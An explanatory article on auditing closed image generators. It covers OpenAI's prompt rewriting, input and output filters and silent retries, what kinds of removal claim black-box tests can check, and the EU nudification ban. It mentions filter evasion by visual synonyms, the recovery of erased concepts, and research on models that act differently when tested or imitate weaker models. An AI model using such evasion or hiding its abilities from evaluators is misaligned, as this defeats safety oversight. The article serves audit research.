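# Testing closed image generators when prompts are rewritten and outputs are filtered

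## What happens between the prompt and the picture

An image generator is a model that turns text, and sometimes input pictures, into a new picture. What it can produce depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts using a very large collection of captioned pictures. Given enough captioned pictures of cats, the weights come to encode roughly what cats look like and which words go with them. The weights also come to encode painters' styles, famous faces, company logos and naked bodies, whether or not the developer wanted them to.

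Developers sometimes claim to have removed such a concept from a generator. Strictly, removal means changing the training data or the weights so that the generator cannot produce the concept. A filter is weaker, because the generator can still produce the concept and another component keeps the result from the user. Anyone who has the weights can test the difference fairly directly by running the generator by itself. DALL-E 3 and the GPT Image models that followed it are closed. OpenAI keeps their weights private, so an outside tester enters a prompt and gets back a picture or a refusal.

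The tester reaches the whole service, or pipeline, which includes the generator, a language model, several filters and sometimes an automatic retry. The language model fills in details because people type short, vague prompts and generators do better with long, specific ones. Companies add filters because a generator trained on a wide range of pictures will sometimes produce images they would rather not publish, and adding a filter is usually much quicker than retraining the generator.

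An end-to-end test sends prompts to the whole pipeline and records only what comes back, so it measures every component at once. Each component is then a possible confound, because it could produce the same result as the cause under test. If a thousand prompts yield no nudity, the model itself may be unable to generate it, or a filter may have blocked it.

### One request through DALL-E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) gives an unusually full public account of such a pipeline. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. This one dates from when OpenAI was adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT, its chat assistant, which then ran on the language model GPT-4. The card lists the safeguards but not the order in which they run, so the sequence here is a plausible reconstruction.

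Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a picture of someone having a picnic. GPT-4 receives the message and can decline to write an image prompt, though a picnic gives it no reason to. Declining would be a chat-model refusal, which happens before the generator runs and so provides no direct information about the generator's weights.

The message also has to pass the input filters, which can stop a request before a picture is generated. OpenAI used classifiers, including its existing Moderation API, to find messages that might break its usage policy. It also used blocklists of forbidden text in a range of categories, which it compiled from its work on DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users. The card does not specify whether the blocklists applied to the user's words, the rewritten prompt or both. Input filters have a known weakness to what OpenAI calls visual synonyms.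 For example, a user who wants blood can ask for "red liquid", which contains no word for the filter to match.

GPT-4 then acts as the rewriter. It writes the delivered prompt, the text that the generator receives, which may differ a good deal from what the user typed. OpenAI tuned this step so that a vague request would produce a more detailed prompt. The picnic request might become "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park", with snacks laid out on a checkered blanket, a prompt that OpenAI prints in the card.

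Some of the rewriting is meant to enforce policy more than to improve the image. GPT-4 was meant to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically and give unspecified people specific attributes. In one of the card's examples, a request for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby becomes "A professional basketball player as a jockey". If the pipeline then returns a picture of some other tall man on a horse, it has made a silent substitution, which means that the picture shows something other than what the user asked for and the user isn't told. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, a news report on the card, calls the rewriting "a stealth moderation system", which seems fair. The generator may still be able to draw LeBron James. OpenAI lists this example among cases where an early version drew public figures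 although nobody had explicitly asked for them.

Rewriting can also cause errors unrelated to policy. In one example from OpenAI, the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings. In another pair of prompts, adding only the word "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. Even a one-word edit by the rewriter can therefore change parts of the picture that the word does not mention.

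The rules for all this were mostly in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. OpenAI also tried a second rewriting pass by another language model. On OpenAI's own relative scale of how well prompts matched the behaviour it wanted, the tuned system prompt alone scored 64.0, and the best version with a second pass scored 77.1. OpenAI launched with the system prompt alone, for reasons of speed, performance and user experience. A company can edit a system prompt in an afternoon, so the same typed words can reach the generator in a different form next week even if the weights haven't changed. A tester who wants to know what the generator received has to recover that text separately.

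DALL-E 3, a diffusion model, then generates the picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, each guided by the delivered prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so any one result is a sample of the pictures that the weights and prompt can produce.

Output filters can still withhold the finished picture. OpenAI built its own classifier for "racy" content, meaning content that could contain nudity or sexual material. A frozen copy of CLIP converts the picture into a list of numbers that reflect its content, and a small additional model turns those numbers into a safety score.

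OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training pictures according to whether their prompts looked unsafe, but prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe pictures, so the labels were too noisy to use. OpenAI cleaned them with a Microsoft image-analysis service, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off. To make the classifier respond to small offensive regions in otherwise innocent pictures, it pasted pieces of racy pictures into a fifth of the area of harmless ones, and pasted harmless pieces into others as a control. In use, the classifier could score three overlapping crops of a picture and keep the highest score. Such a filter will block many pictures that users never learn about.

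### The retry

When DALL-E 3's output classifier detected a racy picture, the pipeline sent the prompt to the generator again with a special flag set. The flag made the generator use the racy classifier during sampling to steer away from racy pictures.

OpenAI describes the method as its own algorithm based on classifier guidance, a technique that Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol published in 2021. In the textbook form, an ordinary diffusion step moves the half-finished picture x in the direction that makes it a more probable picture for the prompt:

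ordinary direction = ∇ log p(x | prompt)

Guidance away from racy content subtracts a second term:

guided direction = ∇ log p(x | prompt) − s · ∇ log p(racy | x)

Here p(racy | x) is the classifier's estimate that the picture is racy, ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and s sets how strongly the classifier influences each step. When s is zero, the sampler behaves normally. With a larger s, each step lowers the racy score but moves the picture further from what the generator would otherwise have drawn. OpenAI's variant may differ in detail, but the principle is the same, and the weights never change.

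The picnic prompt shows why a developer might want the retry. According to The Decoder, the early version of DALL-E 3 produced a muscular, almost naked man for that prompt, while the launch version focused on the food. OpenAI reports that on a set of prompts chosen to provoke such unintended results, the rate of racy or borderline images fell to 0.7% at launch. The launch version also had other safeguards, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the retry.

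For anyone testing the weights, the retry is worse than a plain block, because a block at least leaves a trace. If the generator's first picture of a picnic is indecent and the retry succeeds, the user sees only an acceptable picture. The tester loses the one piece of evidence that the weights can produce indecent images, and gets a picture that suggests they can't. That picture is also not an ordinary sample from the generator, since a second model helped to choose it.

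### Which layers reach the weights

In the 2023 card, OpenAI places only one kind of measure at the level of the model itself, the filtering of training data. It tried to remove the most explicit material, including graphic sexual and violent content and some hate symbols. Compared with DALL-E 2, it relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower filters for particular sub-categories instead. It did this because women were over-represented in the pictures that the broad filters removed, so strict filtering had biased the model against generating women. The change gave OpenAI a larger training set and presumably let through more of the mildly sexual pictures that the older filters would have caught.

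Filtering the training data changes what a model can learn, but it may not remove the model's ability to generate the filtered content. OpenAI writes that the early version of DALL-E 3 could still generate racy content. It is unclear from the system card whether the launch version had the same weights. Still, OpenAI launched with an output classifier and a retry step aimed at racy images, which would have been of little use if the model couldn't generate them.

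Everything else on the list leaves the generator itself unchanged. Chat-model refusals, input classifiers, blocklists, rewriting and output classifiers can all change what the user receives, but a company could switch them all off without changing the generator's weights. The retry does interfere with sampling, but it uses the classifier's output only for the one picture being generated.

Artists' styles are the clearest case. OpenAI says the model can imitate the style of some artists when the prompt includes the artist's name. In response, it made the system refuse requests for the style of a living artist and added a blocklist of living artists' names. It reports no change to the training data or the weights. The rule did not cover Picasso, who is dead, and the card shows a "Picasso-inspired cat" next to a cat from the same prompt without his name. By OpenAI's account, then, the 2023 safeguards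 hid living artists' styles without removing them from the model.

### The pipeline in late 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a different kind of image generator, which its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes as embedded natively in GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The new generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model builds a sentence. It can also take pictures as input and transform them. With both abilities in one network, it is much harder to separate the rewriter from the generator than it was with DALL-E 3, where one model wrote the prompt and another drew the picture.

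The later cards nevertheless describe several checks on an image request. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), safety classifiers examine the request before it reaches the generator, and the service refuses it at that stage if it breaks policy. A "safety reasoning model", a separate multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks all text and pictures going into the generator and can stop generation. It also checks the finished picture and can withhold it, so the same model filters both input and output. OpenAI has also measured how much the prompt and image layers catch, which affects what a tester can infer from a refusal.

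OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the same structure with some changes. Language models now carry out the policy checks at the start of the pipeline. The pipeline analyses an uploaded picture together with the prompt, to catch edits that look harmless when the picture or the prompt is checked alone. OpenAI says the monitor is trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as about policy. According to the card, safety classifiers also help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive material, including explicit material, in training, but the card does not claim that all such material is removed.

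| Stage | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT (October 2023) | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters for graphic sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols | No description in the card | Classifiers that prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive material |
| Before the request reaches the generator | Chat-model refusals, input classifiers, blocklists | Safety classifiers | Policy checks by language models |
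| Changes to the request | Rewriting by GPT-4 | In thinking mode, reasoning, web search and conversion of adversarial requests into safe ones | No description in the card |
| At the generator's input | No separate check described | Safety reasoning model checks text and pictures | Safety reasoning model checks text and pictures |
| Finished picture | Output classifiers, flagged retry for racy pictures | Safety reasoning model | Safety reasoning model |

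The biggest new feature in Images 2.0 is thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tools. The service can now search the web, produce several pictures from one prompt and add researched detail to a bare request. This affects any test of the model's weights.

Thinking mode can make a generator's ability hard to detect. OpenAI trained the thinking model to transform adversarial requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's own adversarial test, thinking mode generated policy-violating pictures less than a third as often as standard mode did, before any output filter had acted, and OpenAI attributes the difference to this training. From outside, the result looks much like a generator that has lost the ability. When the service does not announce the change, this is another form of silent substitution, but it comes from the model's training, so a tester cannot trace it to a blocklist.

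Web search can also supply an ability that the generator lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model's knowledge ends in December 2025, and that without live web search it cannot accurately render people, products or events that emerged later. A picture of a product launched in 2026 may therefore be correct because the system found a web page about it. Search could also let the system draw a concept that the developer really had removed from the generator.

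OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version on 4 November for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other software sends requests to the model. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports a new API setting, "complexity", which controls how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. Two testers who send the same prompt to the same generator at different complexity settings may therefore be testing different amounts of intermediate work. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for 2.6, which is a good starting point for anyone testing that version, since the safeguards had already changed between 2.0 and 2.5.

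### Which of these systems a tester can still reach

DALL-E 3 has mostly been withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the model's API shutdown date, and Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove the last DALL-E option from ChatGPT on 30 August 2026. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a customer wrote in March that DALL-E 3 was already disabled (HerrB92, 2026, *Azure OpenAI/Foundry*). An answer on Microsoft's help site mentions a six-month extension for some existing deployments, which would have ended around September.

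OpenAI also plans to shut down the successors, with gpt-image-1.5 ending on 1 December 2026 and gpt-image-2 (from April 2026) on 10 February 2027. It promises as little as three months' notice for image models. If a test report omits the exact model name or the date, readers may soon be unable to check its results.

The exception for DALL-E 3 is Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's free picture service. In late August 2026, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* still listed it as an option there, alongside GPT-4o and a Microsoft model called MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. Microsoft, like OpenAI, puts other systems between the user and the generator. Only GPT-4o is available for editing uploaded pictures, so a tester who moves from text prompts in DALL-E 3 to uploaded pictures also changes generators. When a prompt resembles others that people have used recently, the service may return a stored picture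 instead of making a new one, so sending the same prompt twenty times may produce fewer than twenty separate samples.

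## Deciding which claim about removal is being tested

A company that says it has removed nudity from its image generator could mean at least four things: the training data contained no nude pictures, the model's weights cannot produce one, the service never shows one, or the service refuses requests for one. Companies, journalists and testers often treat these claims as the same, but they require different evidence, and a company can be right about one and wrong about another.

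### Four claims and how they relate

The data claim is about the pictures the generator was trained on. Confirming it requires defining the content, searching the training set for it, and estimating how much the search misses, because the set is too large to check by hand. One clear example in the training set refutes the claim. Pictures from the finished service are very weak evidence either way. Generators combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on plenty of swimwear, marble statues and anatomical drawings may produce a passable nude even if its training data contained no explicit photographs. Failure to produce the content is just as ambiguous, because a model can be trained on a few pictures of something and still not learn to draw it.

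The weights claim is that the generator cannot produce the content, whatever input it receives. This is removal in the strict sense. Failed attempts cannot prove it, because there is always another prompt to try, but it becomes credible when people testing the generator by itself try hard, in varied ways, and keep failing. A single picture refutes it, as long as the content came from the generator and not from an uploaded picture or a web search. An end-to-end test can therefore provide evidence against the weights claim but hardly any for it, because a filter would also stop the pictures from appearing.

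The output claim is that the service does not show the content to users. This claim covers the whole pipeline, so end-to-end tests suit it well. The results depend a good deal on the prompts, however, so an output claim is hard to check without its prompt set. OpenAI tested the launch version of DALL-E 3 on 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for public figures, and the model produced none. OpenAI then ran 500 prompts from early users that it already knew were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% did.

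The refusal claim is that the service declines requests for the content. Either this claim or the output claim can hold without the other. Of the 500 prompts from early users, DALL-E 3 refused 62.8% and answered about 36.5% with a picture that showed no public figure, although some of that 36.5% may not have asked for anyone in particular. A service could also refuse every request for nudity and still show some in response to other prompts. The early DALL-E 3, for example, drew an almost naked man for a prompt about a picnic.

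The only fairly safe inference between these claims is that a service will not show what its weights cannot produce, unless the content arrives by another path such as web search. Leaving something out of the training data does not guarantee that the weights cannot produce it, because generators can combine concepts they learned from other material. If the weights cannot produce it, that does not prove it was absent from the training data, since a developer can alter the weights after training.

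| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Does an end-to-end test bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the content was not in the training data | A search of the training set with a known miss rate | A clear example in the training set | Hardly |
| Weights: the generator cannot produce it | Long and varied failure on the generator alone, including attempts to bring the concept back | One picture of it that the generator made | A success can refute it, but failures cannot confirm it |
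| Output: the service does not show it | A rate near zero on a stated set of prompts, for a stated version and date | A clearly higher rate, or a single picture if the claim is "never" | Yes, directly |
| Refusal: the service declines requests for it | Refusals of nearly all requests in a stated set | Requests that the service fulfils, or answers with some other picture | Yes, directly |

Whatever its type, a claim also has to be specific before anyone can test it. For an illustrator's style, a usable output claim might be that when 200 prompts naming her are sent through the API to a given model name during a given week, no more than 2 return a picture that two out of three people who know her work would take for hers. The numbers here are arbitrary, but without some numbers and some judges, the company and the tester can look at the same pictures and each conclude that the pictures support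 their side.

### What OpenAI claimed for DALL-E 3

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had "made an effort to filter the most explicit content" from the training data. This is a rather weak data claim, because an effort can fall short and this one targeted only the most explicit content. Less explicit images, such as a nude from a life-drawing class, presumably stayed in.

When OpenAI says it "lowered the threshold" of its broad filters, it means that the filters let more pictures through. The phrase can easily be taken to mean the opposite, because an alarm with a lower threshold goes off more often.

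OpenAI made no weights claim about sexual content. The early version's racy pictures, a few of which showed nudity in a medical setting, do not contradict the data claim, because "racy" is a much wider category than "the most explicit". Someone who obtained a nude from DALL-E 3 in 2023 had found a gap in the output filters but had not refuted the data claim. Nor would any number of refusals have supported it.

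OpenAI was more direct about artists. It admitted that the model can imitate some of them by name, which is close to the opposite of claiming that their styles were removed from the weights. A refusal under its rule for living artists was therefore never evidence of removal. A blocklist matches names, so it produces the same refusal whether the model can imitate a painter closely or was never trained on the painter's work. The rule also depends on whether the artist is alive, so it stops covering an artist's style when she dies, even though the weights haven't changed.

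OpenAI referred to "some" artists without listing them, so it has neither claimed to have removed a particular illustrator's style nor admitted that the model learned it. Even for an artist on the blocklist, the refusal covers only her name, and other prompts can also draw on what a generator has learned. The early version of DALL-E 3, for example, sometimes drew real public figures for prompts as vague as "a famous pop-star". A careful description of an artist's brushwork and subjects might similarly reproduce her style, although OpenAI reports no test of that.

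### Later claims about training data and opt-outs

OpenAI's statement that classifiers help to "prevent or reduce" harmful material in the training of ChatGPT Images 2.5 is also a data claim, but it is harder to refute than the one from 2023 because it would be true even if the classifiers had caught only a tenth of the explicit pictures. In 2023, OpenAI at least named the categories it tried to filter and admitted that some filters had become looser. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much got through, which a data claim needs to be worth testing.

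Opt-outs raise a similar difficulty because the term covers two promises. An artist who opts out of training asks the company to leave her pictures out of future training sets. Compliance supports a data claim about later models but does not change existing weights. It also leaves other people's imitations of her work in the training data. Someone who opts out of depiction asks the service not to generate images of him, which the company can do quickly with a filter.

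OpenAI's opt-out list from March 2025 is of the second kind. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on the launch of image generation in GPT-4o, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained that the company did not want to decide who counts as important enough to protect, and instead offered the list to "anyone who can be depicted by our models". This wording implies that the models can depict these people. If a politician joins the list and the service stops drawing him the next day, a before-and-after test would support an output claim about him, and the list would be the best explanation. The list covers people, so an artist cannot use it to protect a style.

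Jang's remarks on hate symbols show a developer choosing against removal. In 2023 OpenAI filtered pictures of some hate symbols out of DALL-E 3's training data. Two years later Jang argued that a complete ban on symbols such as swastikas "could erase meaningful conversations", and described work on better ways to identify and refuse harmful uses. A service that draws a swastika for a history lesson but refuses to put one in a threatening poster needs a generator that can draw swastikas. For content like this, a service can refuse most hateful prompts under a policy that only works if the weights claim is false. Checking whether the developer wanted removal is therefore a useful step before testing for it.

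### Degrees of removal

The weights claim has several versions, some stronger than others. If a developer wants to get rid of one illustrator's style, the lightest measure is to steer the generator away from it during sampling, as DALL-E 3's retry did with racy pictures. This is not removal in the strict sense, because the weights don't change and the style returns as soon as someone switches the steering off.

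A stronger measure is to retrain the generator so that the illustrator's name produces generic drawings. The model may still represent elements of her style, such as a way of drawing hands or a habit of leaving half the page empty. A description, a reference picture or a little extra training might bring them out, and experimenters have recovered supposedly erased concepts from open models in such ways. In the most thorough case, the model has lost the representation itself, and relearning the style takes about as long as it would for a model never trained on her work.

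These differences can be written as conditions. Let C be the set of pictures that show the concept, z an input to the generator, θ its weights and ε some small probability:

removal by name: P(picture in C | z, θ) ≤ ε for every prompt z that names the concept

removal for all inputs: P(picture in C | z, θ) ≤ ε for every input z

robust removal: P(picture in C | z, θ′) ≤ ε for every input z and for all weights θ′ that k steps of further training, or fewer, can reach from θ

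Robust removal implies removal for all inputs, which implies removal by name, but neither implication holds in reverse. The number k must stay well below what a model with no knowledge of the concept would need to learn it, because almost any generator can learn almost anything with enough training.

Someone outside a closed service cannot change the weights θ, so end-to-end tests cannot examine robust removal. The tester also chooses the input z only through a rewriter, which may take out the concept's name. The tests can still refute removal for all inputs if a description or reference picture makes the generator produce the concept. How strong a claim needs to be depends on who will hold the weights. Removal for all inputs may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but a company that publishes them has to consider people who will retrain them.

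A generator may also be unable to draw something that nobody removed. OpenAI's testers asked DALL-E 3 for a picture of a molecule of tabun, a nerve agent, and the result was chemically wrong. Probably nobody had erased this ability, and the generator had never learned enough chemistry to draw the molecule correctly. Crediting a developer with removing an ability requires evidence that an earlier version, or the same model before the change, had it.

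### What the EU ban applies to

On 2 December 2026, a European ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material began to apply. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). With fines this large, it matters whether a company must change its model's weights or only prevent its system from outputting such images.

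The ban is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, and it attaches to the AI system. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* uses the same term. A system in this sense can be built on a general-purpose model, and for an image service it corresponds roughly to the pipeline. For the companies that put systems on the market, the rule has this structure:

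prohibited = intended purpose, or (foreseeable and reproducible output, and inadequate safeguards)

The first alternative covers apps whose purpose is to make such material. General image services fall under the second, which has two conditions. Making the material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system that a user can get without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

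So the duty applies to the system together with its safeguards. The article does list training and capabilities among the features that can make the output foreseeable. A generator would pass if its weights cannot produce the material, but it would also pass if they can and the filters around it are adequate. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate such images. It lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards, without ranking them. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* gives two examples, safe prompt design and abuse detection, neither of which changes the weights.

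Of the four claims, the output claim comes closest to what the law requires, though the law does not require that prohibited material never appear. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account. One prohibited picture would refute a weights claim, but it would not by itself establish a breach. A tester would want to check whether ordinary users can repeat the result. Because the rule also requires the company to correct reported misuse, the tester would then report the result and try again later.

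The prohibited category also doesn't correspond well to anything a developer could remove from a model's weights. Whether an intimate image is lawful can depend on whether the person in it consented, which can't be determined from the image itself. The ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, but not cartoonish bodies or nudes that depict no one in particular. A company could therefore comply even if its generator is very good at producing nudes. Filtering explicit pictures out of the training data, however, might not be enough for a service that edits uploads, because the user's photograph supplies the identity and the generator only has to add a plausible body.

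A generator's weights matter more once a company publishes them, because anyone who downloads them can run it without the filters. Under the European Union's text, corrective measures should take account of how a company releases its system. The text mentions open-source releases, but it is not obvious whether deleting a filter counts as a "significant technical modification". The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may clarify this. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged in October that the new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found live manipulated sexual imagery of eight, all women.

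Because the law focuses on systems, two apps can use the same closed generator and only the one with poor safeguards would break the law. Different authorities may judge the two apps. The EU's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, where the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it uses, and national authorities handle most other cases. A finding against one app would be weak evidence about the other, and even weaker evidence about whether anyone had removed anything from the weights they share.

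The law also limits how compliance can be tested. For child sexual abuse material, the regulation allows legitimate red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, but only where national law already provides a "without right" defence. An outside tester without clear legal authority should not attempt this testing. Intimate imagery of adults is easier to test because the ban does not cover images whose subject has explicitly consented. A test can use photographs of volunteers who have agreed to that specific use, and unless the service can check consent, its filters will treat the volunteers like anyone else.

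## Why pictures and refusals alone do not reveal what the weights hold

Imagine two image services. In the first, the developer has erased an illustrator's style from the generator so thoroughly that no prompt can bring it back, and has added no filter. In the second, the developer has left the generator unchanged and added an output filter that recognises the style every time. The second service discards any picture the filter catches and generates another from fresh noise until one passes. The user sees only that one.

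Now suppose that the erased generator draws exactly what the intact one draws on the occasions when it happens to leave the style out:

P(picture | prompt, erased generator) = P(picture | prompt, intact generator, style absent)

Both services then return the same pictures equally often for every prompt. Redrawing takes longer, but the erased service could add a delay to match. A tester therefore could not tell the services apart, even by sending each one a million carefully chosen prompts.

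No real filter is perfect, but the rest of this set-up is plausible. DALL-E 3 also made a second attempt when its filter detected a racy picture, although it steered that attempt away from racy content.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a general form of this argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, for tests of whether a language model has the values its developer intended. Two hypotheses about a model are behaviourally equivalent under a test if each possible set of results has the same probability under both. No rule for interpreting the results can then separate them, because any rule would reach each verdict equally often under both. The paper's main theorem is about models that can detect when someone is testing them. The two image services don't need that ability for the argument to apply, since they treat every user alike.

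Bayes' rule shows what this does to a tester's beliefs:

odds of erasure after the test = odds before the test × P(results | erased) / P(results | filtered)

For these two services the last fraction is always 1, so the test doesn't change the tester's odds. Anyone who is more confident after a clean test must be relying on something else, such as an assumption that the filter could not be that good.

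Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a related result that no behavioural test can distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. In the image service, the filter makes the system behave like one with a weaker generator, even if the generator itself imitates nothing. Mahran's theory covers this case because the evaluator can test either the bare model or the whole deployed system.

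Mahran also finds that a system that can make fine distinctions can act as if it couldn't, but a system without that ability cannot act as if it had it. Similarly, a filter can withhold a picture but cannot make one, so a single success can refute the claim that a model's weights lack an ability, but even a thousand failures can't confirm it.

### Why the difference matters if users cannot see it

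An employee could switch off the filter, and the generator would again produce images in the illustrator's style. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that suppress a concept by attaching extra modules to an image generator, because anyone who can remove the modules can undo the suppression.

Researchers who study machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, make a similar distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which targets a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets its outputs. *Position* (2026), writing about language models, says that changing the system around a model without changing the model itself should not count as unlearning. Its standard is to compare the model with one retrained without the data in question.

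Weights can also suppress a concept without losing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 methods for making image classifiers, which label pictures, forget a class of objects. The researchers found features inside each network that corresponded to the forgotten class and strengthened them while the network was running. For most of the methods, this restored much of the network's ability to recognize the class. The result is only suggestive for image generators, but a generator might likewise fail to produce the illustrator's style on any prompt and still hold much of it.

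### The rate that users see

The two services are extreme cases of one calculation, which follows a typed prompt x through the pipeline. It needs four quantities:

- r(x′ | x) is the chance that the rewriter delivers x to the generator as x′.
- a(x′) is the chance that the service stops the request before the generator draws anything.
- g(x′) is the chance that the generator's picture for x′ shows the concept.
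- b is the chance that the output filter withholds a picture that shows the concept.

A user sees the concept only if the request gets through, the generator draws the concept and the filter misses it. The rate at which users see it, S, is therefore

S(x) = Σ r(x′ | x) · [1 − a(x′)] · g(x′) · [1 − b]

where the sum runs over every prompt x′ that the rewriter might deliver. A weights claim is about g, but the tester only observes S. The erased service has g = 0 and the filtered service has b = 1, and either is enough to make S zero.

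Small positive rates are just as ambiguous. If the rewriter leaves a prompt alone and users see the concept 1% of the time, all of these generators fit:

| Chance that the generator draws the concept (g) | Requests stopped early (a) | Pictures of the concept withheld (b) | Rate that users see (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 1% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 1% |

In black-box testing, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs and cannot study the filters separately. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the method's main weaknesses.

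In the forum post *API Issue*, a developer using gpt-image-2 through the API with moderation set to low reports that a request for six pictures returned only an error from the safety system, although the same kind of request always worked in ChatGPT. The developer concluded that either the model was making bad pictures or the moderation was much stricter than in ChatGPT. In the notation above, the missing pictures could mean either that g is high or that the filter is withholding harmless pictures.

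S is still a useful measurement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits because their results reflect how a system would behave in practice, and argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This is a strong argument for using such audits to test an output claim, which is about S, but a much weaker one for using them to test a weights claim.

### What counting refusals adds

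A tester who also counted refusals could tell the generators in the table apart. The one with g = 1% has no filters and never refuses, while the one with g = 100% refuses 99% of the time. Counting refusals therefore narrows the possible values of g, sometimes by a lot.

Suppose for now that the rewriter leaves the prompt alone and every block produces a visible refusal. The tester sends the prompt many times and sorts the results into pictures that show the concept (S), pictures that don't (N) and refusals (B), so that S + N + B = 1. The generator must draw the concept at least as often as users see it, so g is at least S. By the same reasoning, it must leave the concept out at least as often as users see pictures without it, so 1 − g is at least N. Together these give

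S ≤ g ≤ S + B

The counts alone cannot narrow this range. Any value in it can be written as S + t, where t lies between 0 and B. An output filter would produce exactly the same counts if it withheld a share t of all the pictures because they showed the concept and a further share B − t by mistake.

Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range without fixing it. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, introduces the idea with an example from Manski's 1989 work, in which a researcher wants to know what share of homeless people have a home six months later but can find only some of them. If the researcher finds 60 of 100 people and 24 of those have a home, the true share is between 24% and 64%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, proves the same bound for surveys with missing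 answers. Refused pictures are like the 40 people the researcher could not find.

A tester can reduce the range to a single number by making the usual assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, so that g equals S / (1 − B). With S at 1% and B at 30%, this estimate of g is 1.4%, near the bottom of a range that runs up to 31%. Manski notes that the data cannot refute this assumption, because the cases that might contradict it are missing.

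The assumption is fairly reasonable for an input filter, which acts before there is a picture. When the same prompt is repeated, the filter's decisions can't depend on what the generator would have drawn each time. The assumption makes little sense for an output filter, which is there to pick out pictures that show the concept. Testers often can't tell from a refusal message which filter acted. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and a tester who reports 1.4% gives up a dependable range for a precise number that depends on where the blocking happened.

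Sending more prompts doesn't narrow the range either. Molinari distinguishes sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from an identification problem, which remains until someone collects a different and better kind of data. After ten thousand prompts the tester knows S and B very accurately, but the range is still B wide.

Refusals can spoil a before-and-after test. Suppose a company announces that it has removed the illustrator's style. Before the change, 20% of requests returned her style and the system refused 5%. Afterwards, 1% return her style and the system refuses 60%. Any of the refused requests might have produced her style, so the generator's own rate was between 20% and 25% before and is between 1% and 61% now. That rate may have risen even though users see her style less often.

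### When the prompt changes or the block is silent

A rewriter weakens the bound on any particular prompt. If it always changes x, r(x | x) is zero and g(x) drops out of the sum for S. The tester has then learned nothing about how the generator would respond to x as typed, so g(x) could be anything from 0 to 1. The range from S to S + B still holds for the average of g over the prompts the generator received, but the tester has not seen those prompts.

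In between are rewriters that sometimes leave a prompt alone. If ρ is the share of requests that arrive unchanged, the worst cases give

(S + ρ − 1) / ρ ≤ g(x) ≤ (S + B) / ρ

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. For the upper end, suppose that every picture of the concept and every refusal came from an unchanged prompt. For the lower end, suppose that as many pictures of the concept as possible came from rewritten ones. With S at 1% and B at 9%, a service that never rewrites puts g(x) between 1% and 10%. If half the prompts arrive unchanged, the range is 0% to 20%, and if only a tenth do, it covers everything from 0% to 100%.

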